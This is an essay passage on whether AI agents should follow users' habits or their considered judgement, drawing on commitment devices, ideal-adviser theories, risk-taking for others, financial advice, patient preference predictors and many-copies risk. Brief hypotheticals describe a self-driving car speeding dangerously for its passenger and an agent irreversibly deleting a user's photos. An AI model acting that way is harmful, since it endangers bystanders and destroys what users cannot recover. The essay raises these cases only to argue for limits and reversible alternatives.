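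Binding can overcome present bias. In Beshears and colleagues' example, when the alarm rings, the effort of getting up counts for −4 and the later benefit for only +3, so the traveller stays in bed. If she had agreed the evening before to a fine worth −1.5 for missing the taxi, staying in bed would count for −1.5 and getting up for −1, so she would get up and never pay the fine.

This works only if she has judged her weakness correctly. On a harder morning the effort might be worth −5, which makes getting up worth −2. She then stays in bed and pays the fine as well, although the evening before she would still have wanted to get up. A fine of 3 would get her up on both mornings. But if she is ill and getting up is worth −9, she will be right to stay in bed and will still have to pay the larger fine.

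People do misjudge their future self-control. Gym members may choose a monthly contract to make themselves go, since it makes each further visit free, and DellaVigna and Malmendier accept that this could explain part of the overpayment. But monthly members also waited an average of 2.3 full months after their last visit before cancelling, and paid $187 in fees over that time. In the paper's calculations, members who rarely went and foresaw their own present bias would cancel within about two weeks, even if the bias was strong. Those who wrongly expected more self-control would delay for about as long as the actual members did.

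The contracts also suggest that a commitment works better if it expires by default. A monthly contract continued until the member cancelled it, while an annual one lapsed unless she renewed. On average, full-price monthly members lost $614 compared with paying per visit, and annual members lost nothing, though some of this difference may be because more frequent visitors tended to choose the annual contract. If the traveller tells her agent to enforce early taxis, the instruction should probably lapse after a few months, so that she has to decide again.

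She also needs to be able to cancel the rule. Many of the players who configured an agent in Fernández Domingos and colleagues' experiment wanted to make their own decisions next time, even though deciding in advance had kept most of them cooperative. One solution is to let the traveller cancel the rule whenever she likes but have the change take effect after 24 hours, too late to affect tomorrow's taxi. In an emergency, the agent could let her cancel a single trip at once if she says why. It shouldn't judge her reasons, because then it would be enforcing its own opinion about when she may sleep in.

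Binding doesn't help users who don't believe they have a problem, because they won't ask for it. The members who most overrated their self-control were presumably among those who wasted the most money.

### What would she want if she knew everything?

A more ambitious target is what the user would choose with full information. Peter Railton (1986) proposed that something is good for a person if a fully informed version of her, reasoning without error about her actual situation, would want her to want it. Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

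Loeb (1995) attributes the appeal of ideal-adviser theories to two intuitions. A person's good seems to depend on what moves her, and what moves her seems a better guide when she is well informed. An agent that could consult the traveller's ideal adviser would therefore stay connected to her own wants while avoiding her mistakes about traffic.

The adviser recommends what would suit the traveller, which can differ from what the adviser would do in her place. Someone who knew that tomorrow's security queue would last four minutes could arrive very late without worrying. The traveller doesn't know this, so she would be foolish to try it. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) argues that the informed self can't reasonably want her to want something that would be irrational for her. Its recommendations are therefore limited by the information it could reliably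 convey to her. If the agent can see the length of the queue and tell her, a later taxi becomes reasonable.

David Sobel objected in 1994 that full information would change us too much. According to Murphy (1999), he thought the limitations these theories remove are basic to our ability to value things as we do. Someone who has vividly experienced every life open to her can't also know what it is like to board her first flight with no idea what to expect. If the adviser can't appreciate that experience from the inside, it is hard to see how she could weigh it against everything else.

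Murphy also reports Rosati's objection that the desires of this idealised self would lack authority over the actual person. Suppose the traveller's adviser has learned every fact about airports and now finds waiting at a gate fascinating. The traveller could fairly ask what that has to do with her. Infante and colleagues doubted that SuperReasoner would have a definite preference between fruit and cake. Rosati's objection applies even if he has one, because Joe may have no reason to care about it.

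These objections may not defeat the theory. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* accepts that such theories face serious conceptual and practical difficulties, but argues that they are more plausible than their critics claim. Still, a theory can be right about what is good for people and be useless as an instruction to an agent, because the agent can't consult the traveller's fully informed self. It can only guess what she would want from what its training has taught it about what sensible people want.

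The agent can inform the real traveller a little better by showing her the three real chances of missing the flight and asking again. Shemmer's argument supports this, because the facts that bear on what she should want are the ones she can learn. Her answer will fall short of the ideal, but she will have given it herself, so Rosati's question about authority hardly arises.

### How much of this is deference?

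Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven degrees to which a developer could influence an agent's attitude to risk. The arrival times in this table are illustrative.

| Degree of developer influence | What it might mean for airport taxis | Does the agent have to choose between her 50 and her 90? |
|---|---|---|
| Pure deference | The agent adopts her attitude completely | Yes |
| Deference with guardrails | The same, but never less than 40 minutes | Yes |
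| Partly adjustable default | Everyone starts at 75 minutes, and the agent moves some of the way towards her | Yes, to know which way to move |
| Calibration to a group | She gets the usual time for people like her | No |
| Menu of fixed profiles | She picks "relaxed", "standard" or "tight" | No, she chooses again |
| Fixed profiles for each area | The developer sets 90 minutes for flights and 10 for restaurants | No |
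| One fixed profile | The developer sets one level of caution for everything | No |

The scale measures how much the developer decides, so it doesn't separate the user's behaviour from her judgement. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe pure deference as predicting how the user would act, which favours behaviour. But the developer can decide just as little when an agent follows the user's judgement, corrects errors she acknowledges, asks her, or holds her to a rule she has made. All of these agents can belong in the top row, or in the second if the developer adds limits.

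Averaging what a user does with what she thinks she should do is defensible only if she chooses the weights. If the developer decides to weight every user's habits and opinions equally, the agent has a default that the user can partly adjust, and the developer partly determines how cautious it is.

Users can also bind themselves by choosing from the menu. If the traveller picks the "relaxed" profile in the evening and can't switch before the flight, she has used the developer's fixed setting to carry out her own plan. Because an agent with a fixed profile doesn't pick up the habit she is trying to break, it can serve her judgement better than one that learns from her every morning.

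The ideal adviser, an agent that aims at what its user would want with full information, is the hardest to classify. It is supposed to defer to the user's own standard, but the developer has to decide which facts the imagined user knows, how vividly she knows them and what counts as an error in her reasoning. If those decisions largely determine what the agent does, two travellers with quite different habits and opinions will get the same taxi, much as they would from an agent with a fixed profile.

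## How does the answer depend on the agent's role and the stakes?

What a user can fairly expect of an agent depends on its job. Two very different people may not mind if their assistants book them the same taxi, but they would mind if their assistants sent their friends the same letter. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish a tool, which people use to get a good result, from a representative, which also conveys its client's views and acts in the client's place. On their account, lawyers and personal assistants are representatives, while doctors and travel agents are not.

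A representative should act as its client would, because other people treat its actions as the client's own. When an assistant declines a dinner invitation, the host concludes that the client didn't want to come. Nobody draws conclusions about a patient from the way her surgeon cuts, so the surgeon owes her a good operation and doesn't need to operate the way she would.

By this test the traveller's taxi agent is closer to a tool, since the driver doesn't take a six o'clock booking as a statement about her character. The agent may still have to defer to her, because she is the one who waits at the gate or misses the flight. Faithfulness is a further reason to defer when other people rely on the agent to show them what she thinks or will do.

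### Three rules for taking risks for someone else

The philosopher Johanna Thoma gives a medical example in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022). One treatment is certain to shorten a patient's life by 2 years. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it, so the average loss is 1.8 years. A patient who values every year equally could reasonably choose either. If she is cautious, she may choose the first, giving up about ten weeks of life on average to avoid the risk of losing 18 years.

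Now suppose that someone else has to choose for her, and knows that she is cautious. Thoma describes three rules he might follow:

- Deferential: he adopts her attitude to risk, and picks the certain loss.
- Permissive: he may use any reasonable attitude, including his own, so he may pick either treatment.
- Required: he must use one particular attitude, whatever his own or hers may be. If that attitude is risk neutrality, he picks the gamble.

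Clatterbuck and colleagues think the deferential rule suits representatives and the other two suit tools. Thoma similarly suggests that deference matters more when someone makes a decision the patient would normally make herself than when an official decides which treatments to fund. But the rules match the roles only loosely. Doctors are not representatives, yet Philosophy and Medicine's *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk seeking patients* reports the philosopher Makins's argument that if doctors defer to a patient's preferences about outcomes, they should also defer to her attitude to risk.

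Luc Bovens defends the permissive rule. He thinks a decision-maker is allowed to be more cautious than the patient because he would feel responsible for a disaster that happened on his watch. Thoma replies that if the decision-maker really gets to choose the attitude to risk, it is unclear why he may not also be bolder. Bovens's argument also seems weaker for an AI agent, which presumably would not feel responsible, although its developer may have a reputation to protect.

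When nobody knows the patient's attitude to risk, Buchak would use the most cautious one that is still reasonable. In her example, a carpool driver who finds the rear seat belts broken needs everyone's permission to drive without them, but doesn't need permission to fix them and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this counts the harm of a loss but ignores the harm of a missed gain. A bold client, for example, can complain about a timid financial planner who deprived her of a chance she wanted. Buchak (2026) has since argued that taking risks for one person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among several, which might explain why the worst case should get extra weight.

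None of these rules settles the traveller's case. Thoma mainly considers a patient with one known attitude to risk, whereas the traveller acts on one attitude and may profess another. Thoma also mentions that a cautious person might like, or at least tolerate, someone taking more risks for her than she would take herself. But many of the student drivers in Basu and colleagues' simulator wanted a car that drove more carefully than they did. An agent meant to defer to its user may therefore have to ask her how she would like *it* to take risks.

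### Writing in the user's name

An assistant that writes e-mails is the clearest case of a representative. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine one that arranges meetings for its user, perhaps without revealing that it is an AI. If it is much bolder or more timid than she is, it gives people a false picture of her.

When an agent writes e-mails for someone, it seems sensible for it to copy her usual tone until she asks for something else, because her correspondents are used to it. Suppose she answers e-mails in two blunt lines and thinks she should be warmer. Her colleagues have learned that she means nothing by her bluntness, and a sudden paragraph of sympathy might alarm them.

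Copying the user is a worse standard when the agent makes promises for her. Suppose she agrees to every deadline, misses half of them and thinks she should agree to fewer. An agent that copied her would keep letting people down. If it turned down the requests she couldn't meet, it would sound less like her, but her colleagues would know better what to expect.

Human representatives don't usually predict what their clients would do, either. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, the client decides whether to settle a case. If she rejects an offer, her lawyer can't accept it on the ground that she always gives in eventually. An executor carries out the will, even if the person who wrote it used to change his mind every year. Clatterbuck and colleagues use both lawyers and executors as examples of representatives, which fits badly with their description of pure deference as predicting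 how the user would act. But a will and an instruction to a lawyer are formal decisions. A user who thinks she should write warmer e-mails hasn't made such a decision, so an assistant shouldn't treat her opinion as an order.

Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a user whose assistant sends insults in her name will disown them, because they are so unlike her. People are probably slower to disown an improvement. Someone whose assistant drafts a kinder message than she would have written may feel that it is what she meant, and if she reads it before it goes out, she can make it her own by sending it.

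### Managing someone's savings

A financial adviser's clients mainly want results, but they also have to bear the risks along the way. Clatterbuck and colleagues base their model of a good tool on the broker Charles Schwab, which published figures on how three portfolios would have performed in the past.

| Portfolio | Stocks / bonds / cash | What $10,000 grew to | Average yearly return | Volatility (standard deviation of yearly returns) | Maximum loss |
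|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 30% / 50% / 20% | $389,519 | 8.1% | 9.1% | 14.0% |
| Moderate | 60% / 30% / 10% | $676,126 | 9.4% | 15.6% | 32.3% |
| Aggressive | 80% / 15% / 5% | $892,028 | 10.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% |

(The stated period, 1970 to 2014, covers 45 years, but at these returns the money would have needed about 47 years to grow this much, so there is probably a small error somewhere.)

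Suppose a young client always picks the safest investment but also wants a comfortable retirement. An agent that copied her choices would put her in the conservative portfolio, or something safer. In this history, the conservative portfolio would have left her with $390,000, compared with $676,000 from the moderate one. She hates a bad year, but she also dreads being poor at 70. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that deferring to her short-term caution can conflict with deferring to her caution about retirement, so an adviser has to decide which to follow.

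The traveller's judgement is more cautious than her habits, but this client's aim may require more risk than she usually takes. An agent therefore can't assume that a person's judgement is always more cautious than their conduct. The client also hasn't yet judged that she should own more shares. The adviser can show her the table and ask. If she answers that she would rather have less money and sleep well, her conduct and her judgement agree.

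The rules for human financial advisers combine some deference to the client with a limit that doesn't depend on her attitude, and they don't tell advisers to copy her. In the European Union, the MiFID II directive requires a firm that gives investment advice or manages a portfolio to find out the client's objectives, risk tolerance and ability to bear losses, and to recommend only what suits her. In the United States, Regulation Best Interest has required brokers since 2020 to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment to her. A client's ability to bear losses is separate from both her behavior and her opinions. If she needs the money for next year's rent, she can't afford to lose 44% of it, however willing she is to take the risk.

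European regulators also warn firms against relying on clients' descriptions of themselves. Their guidelines suggest asking how large a loss the client would accept over a given period, instead of whether she feels comfortable taking risks. A client who calls herself comfortable with risk might still balk at losing a third of her savings.

A broker who only carries out a client's own orders usually has lighter duties than an adviser. An AI agent that picks investments and buys them does far more than carry out orders, so the adviser's duties are the better model for it. Even an adviser can't stop a client from moving all her savings into cryptocurrency, as Clatterbuck and colleagues remark, but he doesn't have to help her do it.

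The client's past behaviour still helps predict what she will do. Suppose she puts $100,000 into the aggressive portfolio and its maximum loss reduces that to $55,600. If she panics and switches to the conservative portfolio, she will need about seven and a half years at 8.1% to recover. After the moderate portfolio's worst loss, she would need five years. So if she has a history of panic selling, the agent has a good reason to recommend the moderate portfolio, even if she thinks she should hold the aggressive one.

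A fixed profile also makes it easier for users to know what they are getting. American rules require operators of workplace retirement plans to show people each fund's returns over 1, 5 and 10 years beside a market benchmark, in a form that lets them compare funds. A developer could publish the same kind of record for a "moderate" agent with thousands of users, but an agent that has adapted to one client has a record only with that client.

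### Choosing for a patient who can't speak

When a patient can't make her own medical decisions, a surrogate, often a relative, usually has to make them for her. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes the two usual standards. Under substituted judgement, the surrogate chooses what the patient would have chosen if she were able to decide. Under the best-interests standard, he chooses what would best promote her overall well-being. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into a factual question about what she would have decided and a moral claim that the surrogate should act on the answer. In many countries, he isn't free to override that answer with what he thinks best.

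Surrogates often mispredict what a patient would choose. A 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found that they were right 68% of the time. They also may not act on their predictions. Thoma cites Polman and Wu's meta-analysis of risky choices, which found that people's predictions of what others would choose had little to do with what they chose on those others' behalf.

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical model to help surrogates. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education and other characteristics, and about the treatments they would want in hypothetical situations. To predict what an unconscious patient would want, the model would use the answers of people like her. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes the main objection, that decisions about a patient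 should reflect her own values and not broad correlations across the population.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, responded with a design for a language model fine-tuned on material about the individual patient, such as her e-mails, medical records and interview answers. Critics raised doubts about accuracy, privacy and the effect on families. Two of these critics, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, later helped build a similar predictor, using other machine-learning methods, that was up to 70.6% accurate. That is about as accurate as a human surrogate, and a patient with no family may not have one.

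In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues hope for much more. They point to a study in which language models interviewed 1,052 people and then imitated them in a survey with about 85% accuracy, and they say that this level would beat most human surrogates. But the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If they repeated 80% of them, the models matched only about 68% of their answers, which is no better than surrogates do. (The survey covered social attitudes and not medical treatment, so the comparison is rough anyway.)

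Schwan asked whether such a system should predict the choice the patient would make or the choice most consistent with her values and commitments. Earp and colleagues agree with Schwan that the patient's values are the better target. For example, they would give a patient the drugs she needs through a drip, even though she has always refused them because she was terrified of needles.

An unconscious patient who feared needles won't see the needle, so her fear no longer stands in the way of a treatment she may well have wanted. Similarly, an agent that orders a taxi doesn't share the traveller's trouble with getting up. The decision is harder if a patient refused dialysis for years because she dreaded being a burden to her children. A doctor could call that dread an irrational fear or one of her deepest values, and nobody can now ask her which it was. A system that set her refusal aside would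 rely on its developer's view of which fears to respect.

The accuracy figures are also harder to use when a predictor aims at values, because they have the same weakness as Ellis and Huang's match rates. Researchers test a predictor by asking healthy people which treatments they would choose in imaginary situations and counting how many of their answers it predicts correctly. If a respondent refuses a drip because she fears needles, a predictor that disregards her fear and chooses the drip is marked wrong.

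Ballantyne and Style suggest using the predictor to draft an advance directive, a document that sets out the treatment a person would want. She would correct and approve the draft while she still can, which avoids part of the problem. Someone with a fear of needles, for example, could say whether that fear should count. But Earp and colleagues cite a review that found no evidence that this kind of planning changes medical decisions at the end of life.

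### When other people bear the risk

A person's attitude to risk should count most when she alone bears the risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a passenger who is very cautious about being late. Her self-driving car adopts that caution and drives recklessly, at 30 mph over the speed limit, because it calculates that this gives her the best chance of arriving on time.

Replacing her habits with her judgement wouldn't solve this. She may sincerely think she should speed to be punctual, but the pedestrians haven't agreed to it. The developer needs to set a limit, such as a maximum speed, that applies whether the car follows her habits or her judgement. Within that limit, the car can still take the route she prefers.

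Limits that protect only the user are harder to justify. An investment agent that puts everything into lottery tickets would ruin nearly everyone who used it, and Clatterbuck and colleagues ask whether offering one would be responsible. They treat this as a question about paternalism, because the losses would be the user's own. They also warn developers that releasing an agent without finding out how it handles risk is negligent.

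### When the agent can't undo a mistake

Whether an agent follows what a user does or what she thinks she should do also matters more when a decision can't be undone. If the traveller's agent misreads her and books the early taxi, she loses 40 minutes and can change the setting. Suppose another user has said for years that she should clear out her old photographs, but has never done it. If the agent deletes them and she didn't mean it, she can't get them back. The agent can instead move them to an archive and ask her after a year, which empties the folder now and lets her change her mind.

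Sometimes acting keeps more options open than waiting. If a surrogate is unsure whether a patient would want a ventilator, doctors can often start treatment for a limited time and stop if the patient doesn't improve or if her family finds a letter refusing it. If they don't start, she may die before anyone looks for such a letter. A user can also lose too much if an agent waits, as when a job offer expires at midnight and the agent can't reach the user.

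People tend to make few final, high-stakes decisions, so an agent has little conduct to copy. The traveller has taken many taxis to the airport but has never chosen how to die. For such decisions, an agent will usually learn more from what she has said about them than from what she did in other situations, if she has thought about them.

### Many copies of the same agent

A popular agent makes the same kind of decision for thousands of people. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, argues that this affects how much risk the agent should take. Her "moral proxy problem" is to decide on whose behalf an artificial agent acts. The agent could stand in for "low-level" agents, such as its individual users, or "high-level" agents, such as the developers and regulators who can influence every copy at once.

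In a stylised case from Thoma's talk *Risk imposition by artificial agents*, a self-driving bus is heading for ten people and can't avoid them all. Swerving left would save one person for certain, while swerving right would have a 50% chance of saving three and otherwise save nobody. A cautious human driver might swerve left, and Thoma doesn't think this is obviously irrational or wrong. A bus that stands in for such a driver should be able to do the same.

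A regulator has to consider every bus. In 100 such crashes, always swerving left would save 100 people. Always swerving right would save 150 on average, with less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving fewer than 100. A regulator would therefore find it hard to defend caution in each crash, so Thoma concludes that an agent acting for high-level agents should be risk neutral in its individual choices. Designers usually build agents to maximise the expected value of some objective, which makes them risk neutral about it. Thoma thinks they should examine this default more carefully, because it assumes an answer to the question of whom the agent represents.

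The strength of the argument depends on the odds and the number of crashes. Thoma also gives a closer version of the case, in which swerving right has only a 34% chance of saving three people. That saves 1.02 people on average, but over 100 crashes, always swerving right would save fewer people than always swerving left nearly half the time. The regulator's policy would have to cover about 20,000 crashes before swerving right had a 98% chance of doing better overall, and there are unlikely to be that many.

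Averaging also works only if the copies don't all suffer losses at the same time. The buses crash independently, but a stock market crash hits every aggressive portfolio at once, so a developer with a million clients who own the same shares can't offset one client's loss with another's gain. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that fast, numerous and correlated systems have already caused sudden crashes in financial markets. Having many copies can therefore be a reason for more caution.

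The regulator can add up lives because each one counts equally, but it is less clear that a developer may add up its users' time. If booking later taxis saved the agent's users time on average, a cautious traveller who missed her sister's wedding would still get nothing from the hours other people saved. Thoma also thinks it could be unfair to hold users responsible for choices that make sense only from the developer's position. But users may sometimes want a common rule for their own benefit. In an example Thoma takes from Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, each owner might set her car to protect herself first, even though every owner would prefer all cars to be set to give more weight to other people's safety.

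A single user can average over her own decisions in the same way. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails. Many people would refuse one toss but might accept a hundred, because they would win $125 a toss on average (the report says $250) and have only about a 7% chance of losing money overall. If an agent handles hundreds of small decisions for its user, she may have a good reason to take more risk in each than she did when she made only a few. Her old habits don't reflect that reason, and neither does her old opinion of what she should do, unless she formed it with all those decisions in mind.

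### Should the norms of a role replace preferences?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than aim at anyone's preferences. The people the system affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. The paper argues that preferences are a poor summary of what people value, partly because people may hold values that no single scale can compare.

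The human roles give this view some support. An investment adviser doesn't have to work out from scratch whether to rely on a client's trades or her hopes for retirement, because rules set out what he should ask and what he may recommend. Standards that other people help set can also protect pedestrians, whom the passenger's preferences may leave unprotected.

However, some roles have norms that simply require the agent to follow its client's preferences. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that professional bodies regulate how lawyers treat their clients, while a personal assistant and his employer settle most of this between themselves. If the norm for assistants is to do what the employer wants, an agent that follows it still has to choose between the traveller's 50 minutes and her 90. Medicine has a more developed norm, substituted judgement, but people who accept it still disagree about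 whether it means following the patient's likely choice or her values.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that a good standard would cover more than the target. It could require an assistant to mention patterns it notices, get permission before changing a habit, and undo the change when the user asks. A competent human assistant whose employer kept missing flights would probably do this without a rule.
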